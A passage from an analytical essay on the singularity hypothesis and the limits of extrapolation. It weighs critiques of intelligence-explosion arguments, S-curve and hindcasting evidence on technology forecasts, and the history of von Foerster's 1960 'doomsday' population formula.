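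In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. To show how strong the growth assumption is, he points to a model by Bostrom in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and he finds little.

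Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He wrote that a fairly small difference in their ability to design things seemed to make the difference between producing a computer and producing "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Turing's early machines couldn't design anything either, so they are poor evidence about what happens in the next generation.

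Thorstad also expects diminishing returns, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder. Economists have calculated that the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

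He is right about the pond, but falling productivity alone doesn't stop the loop. Chip density rose roughly three-million-fold in those 43 years, while the research effort needed to keep it growing at the same rate rose only eighteenfold. If better chips had themselves supplied the researchers, the supply would have kept up even if it had doubled only each time density rose 32-fold. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if progress got harder fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved the exponential growth they did.

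This reply assumes that more computing power produces more useful research. Thorstad doubts this because exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, though few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

As with Epoch's index, however, a straight line on one scale can be exponential growth on another. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Software can also improve without more hardware. According to Yudkowsky, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth as much computing power. But people made those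 improvements, so the example shows that better software was possible but doesn't show that a chess program could have found it.

Bottlenecks are a harder problem for defenders. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Thorstad lists mining, power generation and the construction of chip factories as steps that may be hard to speed up. For this reason, *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because developers only have to train a new model, whereas the production loop requires building new factories. Defenders can therefore argue that the software loop would run first, but it would still need computers for experiments, and their number is fixed until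 someone builds more.

### Chollet and Chiang

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. A human brain placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. People can solve hard problems because they have human bodies, a language, an education, and tools and books that other people made. On this view, if a designer improves only the brain, something else will soon limit its intelligence. Chollet thinks civilisation as a whole improves itself and that no individual mind could do so alone.

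The argument works well against a lone machine that becomes all-powerful by thinking. It is weaker against a company that runs many copies of a model that has access to most of what people have written and to the same computers its engineers use. Such a model is already in the environment where AI research takes place. Self-improving programming ability in that one environment would also be enough for Chalmers, even if the machine were helpless elsewhere.

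In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), a *New Yorker* essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's argument with Anselm of Canterbury's argument for the existence of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive, and reasoned that God must exist because a God who existed would be greater than one who didn't. Critics object that nobody can define a being into existence. Chiang suspects Good of the same trick, which would mean that believers have mistaken a definition for evidence. He is comparing the style of proof with religion, whereas Geraci compared the content of the predictions.

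Good's word "unquestionably" leaves him open to the comparison with Anselm, because the definition of an ultraintelligent machine can't determine how quickly successive improvements would shrink. But the comparison doesn't fit the rest of the argument, since Anselm concluded that something exists, while Good's definition implies only that if someone builds such a machine, it could design a better one. Chalmers argues separately that people will build it, and he lists the ways the later steps could fail.

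Chiang's example from programming is more damaging. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and a good one also makes the code run faster. If programmers use a good compiler to compile its own code, they get a faster compiler, but repeating the process gains them almost nothing. The compiler has improved itself, but k falls close to zero after one round. Defenders would answer that a compiler only applies methods its programmers gave it, while an AI researcher could look for new ones. This is a reason to expect a higher k, but it doesn't establish that k would be 1 or more.

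### AI systems in AI research

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, which gives some evidence about the feedback loop. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported results from its R&D Automation Index. Its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a company that sells a model has an interest in a high figure. Even so, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

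These results may look inconsistent, but the bottleneck calculation explains how both can be true. Suppose the 26 percent had taken up 26 percent of the staff's time, and Claude now does it instantly. The people still have to do the other 74 percent, so the work gets faster by a factor of at most

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

A twofold acceleration would require the machines to take over half of the work in this way, and a tenfold one would require nine-tenths. The index doesn't measure time saved, and supervision takes time, so the real factor could be well below 1.35. It could also be higher if Claude allowed the company to run experiments nobody would otherwise have attempted.

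Both sides could have predicted that progress wouldn't have doubled in speed yet, so this does little to decide between them. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which also covers other companies' models, has risen at a fairly constant rate since 2024 too. The evidence would be more informative if the share rose to 80 percent, because the same calculation would then allow a fivefold acceleration. If progress still continued at its present pace, defenders would have to explain why the extra research wasn't speeding it up. A rapid rise in pace would be a problem for Thorstad, though he could still say that it wouldn't last.

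### Whether the argument escapes induction

Good's argument doesn't extrapolate a trend, but the premises it needs depend on past cases. Chalmers supports the extension premise by writing "given the way that computer technology always advances", which is an induction from the history of computing. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation assumed that computer speed would keep doubling as it had in the past, and he later abandoned it. His newer case for high returns uses human evolution. *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from its ape-like ancestors, and humans didn't need vastly larger brains than chimpanzees. He infers that improving a mind doesn't get exponentially harder, at least up to the human level. To apply this to machines, he has to assume that difficulty will grow in a similar way for engineers beyond that level.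 Thorstad also draws his evidence from past cases, but he uses chips and drugs rather than evolution.

Fisher and Severini cite a similar admission by Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future would require present trends in technology to continue and superintelligence to be feasible. He thought both likely, but said that no one could guarantee either before seeing the evidence.

Knowing the mechanism does improve the induction. It helps people choose which past cases to compare, based on whether the same causes are at work, and see when a trend is likely to break. It also gives critics something to test, since a measured k well below 1 would count against an explosion even if earlier trends had been smooth. Someone who accepts the argument only as far as the evidence about returns supports it isn't relying on faith.

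But the argument doesn't give a date. Chalmers allows centuries for his first premise to come true, and Yudkowsky says that no graph can show when the threshold will be reached. A defender who wants to predict 2045 still has to extrapolate from a trend.

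## What the problem of induction does to technological forecasts

Extrapolating a trend to 2045 relies on induction, and philosophers have argued for nearly three hundred years about what justifies induction. Some of their arguments apply to every prediction and so can't help anyone judge a forecast of the singularity, but others help distinguish good extrapolations from bad ones. Researchers have also measured how far such forecasts usually go wrong by testing them on technologies whose later history they already knew.

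### Hume's argument

David Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more simply in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who predict something they haven't observed assume that the future will resemble the past.
2. They could justify this assumption only by a logical proof or from experience.
3. There is no logical proof, because nothing contradictory would happen if nature changed its course.
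4. An argument from experience would be that the future has resembled the past so far and will therefore continue to do so. That takes the assumption for granted.
5. So people have no justification for the assumption.

Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume's argument, but it applies to tomorrow's sunrise as much as to the singularity. A critic can use it to say that nobody has proved that computers will keep improving. The critic would then lose one of the best arguments against the singularity, that rapid growth always levels off in the end, because that is also an induction from past cases.

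All science relies on induction, but that doesn't make every inductive forecast a good one. Defenders of the singularity sometimes argue as if it did. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. The chicken's expectation of being fed had the same form as an astronomer's expectation of sunrise. Hume didn't treat all predictions as equal, and wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence".

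### Goodman's riddle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which patterns people have reason to extend to new cases, and called such patterns projectible. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he invented the word "grue" to show how hard they are to identify. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose the date is the start of 2050. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2050 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue. Today's observations fit both predictions.

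Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" for its record, since people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". That works for emeralds, but forecasters often have to choose between two patterns that both have a good record. Money in a savings account grows exponentially for as long as the bank pays interest, while an epidemic follows something like an S-curve because it runs out of people to infect. The two curves look the same at first, as with the lily pads on the lake.

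Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting firm, calculated how long they look the same in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012). Suppose an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling. The exponential that it resembled at the start is now 1/(1 − p) times as high, so it exceeds the S-curve by

1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p)

| Share of the ceiling reached | Ceiling, as a multiple of the current level | Gap between the curves, as a share of the current level |
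|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 11% |
| 13% | 7.7 | 15% |
| 25% | 4 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |

Modis thinks most people would accept a 15 percent gap as clear evidence that the growth is no longer exponential. At that point the ceiling is still more than seven times the current level. With noisy data, even a 15 percent gap may be too small to notice. The price of transistors, for example, typically departs from its trend by about a quarter in a year.

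In practice a forecaster also fits the exponential to the data, so its difference from an S-curve stays hidden for longer. Modis found that an exponential fitted total American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. By 1951 production had reached about 20 percent of the ceiling he estimated.

The warning that growth will slow therefore comes late. A quantity that starts by doubling every year takes less than three years to go from 13 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent, after which its growth slows.

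METR's time horizons have led to the same dispute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to data that METR had fitted with an exponential. In this analysis, growth in models' basic abilities began to slow soon after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Reasoning then accounted for most of the progress, and the paper projects that growth in reasoning ability will soon slow too. METR's latest measurements can't settle the question because they are at the limit of what its tasks can test, but Epoch's index shows no slowdown so far.

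The individual points on METR's chart also depend on the curve METR fits to each AI model's results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's public data with other statistical models, and one of them gives different horizons and predicts the AI models' successes better overall.

### Are there only S-curves?

Modis doesn't merely say that the two curves are hard to tell apart. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), he claims that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. He bases this on a simple law of growth, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains:

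dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

Here x is the current level, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first because more rabbits have more young. As they approach the number the grass can feed, the term in brackets shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

This approach has had some success. Modis fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species. His curve levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the late 1990s. AIDS deaths followed the curve until about 1995, then fell as treatment improved.

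But few defenders claim that growth in computing will last forever. Their forecasts depend on how high the ceiling is, and an apparently exponential trend gives only a minimum. If a 15 percent shortfall from exponential growth would be visible and nobody can see one, the ceiling is probably at least seven times the current level, but it could also be a million times that level.

Modis also needs a maximum, which he gets from the idea that growth has little effect on society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. He compares growth before that point to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. If computing already has a serious effect, it must have passed that stage, so it can grow only about tenfold more. This is the weakest step in his argument, because office computers had already changed how companies worked by 1990, and today's machines are more than a thousand times faster.

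His own forecasts show how easily someone can set a ceiling too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor at the time had 3.1 billion, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. Doubling every two years would have given about 70 billion. However, Apple's chip also includes a large graphics processor, which makes the exponential forecast look more accurate than it should.

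Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten American adults now use it. His S-curve for total US oil production implied that yearly production would keep falling after its 1970 peak, but drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, and production passed the old record in 2018.

These mistakes show that early data contain little information about the ceiling, whichever curve a forecaster prefers, not that the exponential is right. For one curve that had reached 23 percent of its estimated ceiling, Modis himself gave the ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75 percent in either direction.

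### Twenty-eight milestones and two futures

Modis had earlier collected a set of historical milestones that Kurzweil used for a central chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. These milestones are an even clearer case of data that two different curves could fit. Modis combined 302 events from lists by different authors into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He treated them all as equally important and assumed that shorter gaps between them meant faster change.

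He then fitted the amount of change per milestone with two curves. One was an exponential, and the other was the hump-shaped curve of growth that speeds up and then slows down. The hump fitted only slightly better, but the two gave very different dates for the next milestones:

| Milestone | If change follows the hump | If change follows the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
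| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Under the exponential fit, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and infinite change would follow within a year. As on the chart that Kelly criticized, the growth is hyperbolic because the time between milestones keeps shrinking.

That date has passed, so the exponential fit was wrong. This doesn't confirm the hump-shaped curve, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone could nominate the release of ChatGPT in 2022, eleven years before that curve predicts the next milestone. Modis admits that one of his source lists contained his own guesses. He also suggests that the acceleration may not be real, because people remember recent events better and so list more of them.

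### Kurzweil's reply and the envelope

In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil complains that he had already made the same point about S-curves. He accepts that physics limits even his chain of successive technologies, but estimates that computing per dollar can still improve by a factor of trillions before it reaches that limit. On that estimate, the singularity would come before the limit.

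A trillionfold improvement takes about 40 doublings. Counting from 2012, that would last until about 2052 at one doubling a year, or 2092 at one every two years. Kurzweil's estimate therefore leaves enough room for growth until 2045 at either rate. But engineers may run out of affordable ideas long before they reach a physical limit.

Modis thinks buyers will lose interest first, as they did in ever thinner pocket calculators. He expects computing power to fall short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10⁵⁰ calculations a second by a factor of at least 10²⁵. That would still allow up to 10²⁵ calculations a second, about 500 million times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. A ceiling matters to the forecast only if it is below the level that superhuman intelligence requires. Vinge, who also replied to the chapter, thought the critical question was how much computation and software that is,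 and whether progress will reach it.

Modis also responds to the chain of technologies, arguing that a series of small S-curves forms a larger one, an "envelope", which eventually levels off. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries. Together, the waves form one large S-curve that ended when no stable elements remained to find.

He also proposes a way to tell how close a series of products is to its ceiling. In his model, the small curves last longest at the midpoint of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. Once successive products last only 41 percent as long as the longest-lived one, the series has reached about 80 percent of its ceiling.

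A chain of technologies can level off, so Kurzweil is too quick to call this irrelevant. But the method is hard to use before a series has ended, because no one can know whether its longest stage is still to come. Modis applied it to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared, and the next two versions had each lasted a little over half as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went six years without a successor, longer than XP had. By his own rule, this moved the midpoint by more than a decade.

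### Popper on trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticized thinkers who believed they had found laws of historical development and could use them to predict the future. He argued that they had confused laws with trends. A law, such as the law of gravity, describes what happens whenever its conditions hold, whereas a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Popper gave population growth as an example of a trend that can last for centuries and then change within a decade.

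Fisher and Severini describe an early case of this mistake. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the regular doubling of coal production. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams estimated that world coal output had doubled every ten years in the nineteenth century. At that rate, output would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

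In the mid-2000s, the clock speeds of computer chips stopped rising, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Until then, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, so a faster chip didn't run much hotter. Clock speeds stalled when engineers couldn't lower the voltage further without too much current leaking, but the number of transistors depended on different conditions. Someone who had only charts of the two trends in 2000 could not have told which was about to end, but an engineer who knew about the voltage could have made a good guess.

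Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, applies Popper's charge of historicism to Kurzweil and other futurists. He says he is criticizing their claim that their predictions are scientific, not the predictions themselves. The charge fits Kurzweil when he writes as though the singularity were inevitable. But Perone goes too far when he says that such predictions aren't scientific "by any means". Popper accepted predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will happen". He also thought that astronomers could predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions. A forecast that computing per dollar will double every two years if investment keeps growing at its present rate is conditional in the way Popper wanted, although the chip industry is much less isolated than the solar system.

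### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

Popper had a more ambitious argument, which he put in the preface to the same book:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

He supported the second step by arguing that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. If they knew it today, they would already have discovered it. He also argued that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

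Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The speaker has now invented the wheel by describing it, so its invention is no longer a future event to predict. MacIntyre concluded that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

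The argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not every fact about it. The speaker could have predicted, without knowing how the invention would work, that within ten years half as many workers would be able to move a heavy stone. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. Someone who knew none of the proofs could have correctly predicted that mathematicians would solve at least ten of them within a century.

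Popper's argument doesn't apply to forecasts of a rate. When Moore predicted in 1965 how many components a chip would hold ten years later, he didn't have to describe the chip. Popper said that his argument didn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and gave the example of economic predictions about what will happen under certain conditions.

But forecasters who know only the rate are more vulnerable to the problem of induction than they may realize. If the next doubling depends on a discovery that nobody has made, their only reason to expect it is that such discoveries have arrived on time before. Longer forecasts depend on more of these discoveries. Kurzweil's account of microscopic robots in the brain is even more vulnerable, because it specifies how people will do things that nobody yet knows how to do.

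Popper's argument also gives some support to one part of the singularity idea. If people can't predict their own future discoveries, they have even less chance of predicting those of machines cleverer than they are. That is close to Vinge's claim that forecasters can't see past a certain horizon.

### Testing forecasts on past technologies

Philosophers can say what might go wrong with an extrapolation, but measuring how often extrapolations fail requires data. Researchers can get some through hindcasting, in which they choose a past year, make a forecast using only the data available by then, and compare the forecast with what happened.

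*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for how costs fall, using data on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. The data for each technology included production figures and between 10 and 39 years of inflation-adjusted costs. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who proposed in 1936 that the cost falls by a constant percentage every time total production doubles.

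Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Information technologies improved faster than the others, but their costs followed the same kind of curve. A more complicated formula combining time and total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A better fit therefore doesn't always give a better forecast, which is a reason for caution about both Modis's fits and double exponentials.

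The two best formulas performed so similarly because production also tended to grow exponentially. For solar panels, total production doubled about every three years while the price fell by about 10 percent a year. Three years of falling prices left

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

of the original price, so the price fell by about 27 percent for each doubling of production. As long as production doubles on schedule, nobody can tell from the data whether time or production brings the price down.

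Popper had this kind of condition in mind. If production is what matters, yearly improvement will slow when production stops growing exponentially, and the database had too few such cases to test this. Agreement between the two formulas adds little reassurance. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction.

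Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, focused on the size of forecast errors. They used a version of Moore's law in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's, falls by the usual percentage and then moves up or down at random. A surprise in one year therefore affects all later years. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data.

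In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random surprises that add up. The second comes from misjudging the rate of improvement, which does more damage the further ahead the forecast looks. With m equal to 5, the typical error is about 1.7 times as large at ten years as at five, and about 3.2 times as large at twenty.

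The real errors grew at almost exactly this pace. They were larger overall than the simplest version predicted, because years of fast or slow progress tended to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors agreed well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias, but at longer horizons costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technological trends are too unreliable to extend at all. It is also a practical version of Goodman's answer, because it gives the exponential a track record in forecasting.

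### What a twenty-year forecast is worth

Putting Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three technologies into their formula gives the following forecasts for 20 years ahead, using all the years of data they had for each:

| Technology | Central forecast | 95 percent range | Range in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 22,000 times cheaper | 630 to 770,000 times cheaper | 7 years either way |
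| Computer memory (DRAM) | 8,100 times cheaper | 29 to 2.3 million times cheaper | 13 years either way |
| Solar panels | 7 times cheaper | 30 percent dearer to 71 times cheaper | 23 years either way |

The transistor price forecast could be wrong by a factor of 35, but the price falls so quickly that the forecast would be only about seven years early or late. The forecast for solar panels has a narrower range of prices but a much wider range of dates, because their price falls more slowly. The timing of fast trends is therefore easier to predict, even though Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also tend to be more erratic.

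By this standard, Kurzweil's hardware forecast was poor but not exceptionally so. Computing per dollar in 2022 was 7 to 60 times lower than the formula in his 2001 essay implied, depending on the kind of calculation. A 35-fold error would have been at the edge of the ordinary range for transistors.

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of a singularity in 2045 looked 40 years ahead. For transistor prices over that period, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a range of about 12 years either way, so transistors could reach a price expected in 2045 at any time between about 2033 and 2057. Forty years is further ahead than their main tests looked, and the range covers only the price of a component.

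Forecasts are less certain when they rest on a short history. With only six years of transistor prices instead of 38, the typical error in a 20-year forecast would rise from nearly four years of progress to about six. METR's series goes back only to 2019, so a 20-year extrapolation from it would have the same weakness.

These ranges may also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which ones to drop. The database also contains only technologies for which someone had published enough figures, so it probably leaves out many that failed early. Only nine of the 53 remaining series, including one for the price of milk, had the 26 years of data needed to test the longest forecasts, which looked 20 years ahead.

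The tests also can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Thorstad about what happens once machines do the research. People did the research that made all 53 technologies cheaper, so the error ranges don't account for machines doing it.

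## A growth curve followed to its end date: world population, 1960 to 2026

Farmer and Lafond tested exponential forecasts, which have no end date. A hyperbolic forecast has one because its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the date is usually too far ahead for anyone to check. One such forecast, published in 1960, reached its end date on 13 November 2026.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students. All three thought technology would keep everyone fed, so people would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

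### How the formula reaches infinity

A fruit fly population in a milk bottle follows an S-curve, with growth slowing as crowding leaves less food for each fly. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and form "coalitions" against nature, so a larger population might farm better and survive more dangers. The growth rate would then rise with the population instead of falling.

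If N is the population, they assumed that

(1/N) · dN/dt = a · N^(1/k)

where a and k are constants to estimate from the data. Integrating this gives

N^(−1/k) = (a/k) · (t₀ − t)

and therefore

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k

The formula divides by zero at the date t₀, which they called "doomsday", for any positive value of k. The infinity therefore comes from the assumption about growth per head, and the data determine only when it occurs.

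The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the constants that fitted them best:

| Constant | Estimate |
|---|---|
| t₀, the end date | 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
| K, which sets the size of the population | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
| k, the exponent | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The typical error was about 7 percent. With k so close to 1, growth per head is nearly proportional to population, and each doubling takes half the time remaining before t₀. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

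The decimal 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is more serious about how well the curve fits. It claims that with its equation and the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But Charlemagne would have needed the equation, which was chosen after the data up to 1958 were known.

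They also said they were extrapolating only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is about right in years, but it is misleading because population on their curve doubled fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958, and then had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

### Letters, jokes and a long run of success

According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe the population would become infinite and was using the idea to warn readers about accelerating growth. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly broke character. Von Foerster's papers show that an earlier draft had people "choke" to death.

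*Science* printed two batches of letters in 1961. According to Antena 3's *Apocalipsa* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the work ridiculous and obviously absurd, and the authors firmly defended their mathematics and conclusions. MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one deadpan letter, learned at the last minute that it was a joke, and hurriedly revised his reply.

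"'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies" (1962) is another reply by the three authors, listed in Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers usually call their figures projections, meaning what would follow if births and deaths changed in a stated way, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A projection can be correct even if nothing like it ever occurs, which protects the demographer from being wrong but doesn't help a minister decide how many schools to build.

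The 1960 paper contains both a projection and a forecast. The projection, in its subtitle, is that population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The forecast is that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". Growth did not continue that way, so the projection is still true. The forecast's ten-year margin has not yet passed, but nobody expects it to come true.

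Other people used the equation as evidence. Head Topics' *Heinz von Foerster 2026 Doomsday Prediction Global Population Growth* (2026) reports that a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to defend pesticides. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, it was used to support the argument that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

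Their confidence was understandable, because the formula predicted population well for decades. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites MacEachern's finding that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1987 Umpleby published an update called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

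### The formula and the population counts

Putting the published constants into the formula gives these results, in billions of people:

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 11% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% too high |
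| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 240% too high |

For New Year's Day 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people.

According to MacEachern, population began to fall behind the curve in about 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994. The difference is too small to matter, given how uncertain population counts are.

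The growth rate would have shown much earlier that the formula was failing. The formula implies a rate of 1.6 percent in 1963, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3.7 percent in 2000. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) puts the actual peak at about 2.3 percent, in 1963. By 1980 the rate had fallen to about 1.8 percent, below the formula's figure. Population was still ahead of the formula in 1987 because it had grown so quickly in earlier decades.

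Most of the formula's error came from the shape of its curve. A 1960 forecast that assumed constant growth of 2 percent a year would have predicted 9.8 billion people for 2020, about a quarter too high but much closer than the formula. That kind of growth is exponential and has no doomsday, so the UA.News article is wrong to call von Foerster's model exponential. In 1958, United Nations demographers, who worked from births and deaths separately, had projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was closer than the formula's 6.9 billion.

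On the predicted date, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that the researchers discussed superintelligent computers, among other threats, and debated whether warning people about a catastrophe helps prevent it.

### Why more people stopped producing more births

For the formula to keep working, the population had to grow faster as it became larger and more capable. For a long time it did. Better food and medicine kept more children alive, and they grew up and had children of their own. But falling death rates can add only so much to growth, because once nearly all children survive, few more can be saved. After that, growth can speed up only if people have more children.

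As countries became richer, parents had fewer children, and the global fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Even before 1960, demographers had described this change from high birth and death rates to low ones, which they call the demographic transition. In 1960, women in Japan had about two children each, while women in India, a much poorer country, had about six.

Von Foerster and colleagues used only world totals, partly to reduce the influence of local fluctuations and migration. This sensibly smoothed the curve, but it also hid the evidence that their mechanism was failing. The richest and most technologically advanced countries did not have the fastest-growing populations.

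The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate did fall by about that much, but little of the decline can be credited to the paper's warning. Although some governments tried to limit births, most forcefully in China, fertility also fell in many countries that had no such policy.

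### A new fit with a new end date

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko found that growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then slowly accelerated, and became much faster around 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the population closely followed a hyperbola with an end date of 2030.

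This confirms part of the 1960 result, since 2030 is well within the original margin of error. But it undermines the claim that one curve described two thousand years of population growth. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, while Yakovenko's fit gives about 190 million. The 1960 forecast therefore had only roughly 250 years of suitable history behind it.

The end date is also less certain than the original published margin of 5.5 years suggests. Yakovenko notes that two earlier researchers, using data up to 2000, tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got a decent fit with each by adjusting the exponent. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, gets a reasonably good fit with an end date of 2100 and an exponent of 1.17. The 5.5-year margin measured how closely the data followed one chosen type of curve, and couldn't account for the possibility that growth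 would stop following that type of curve.

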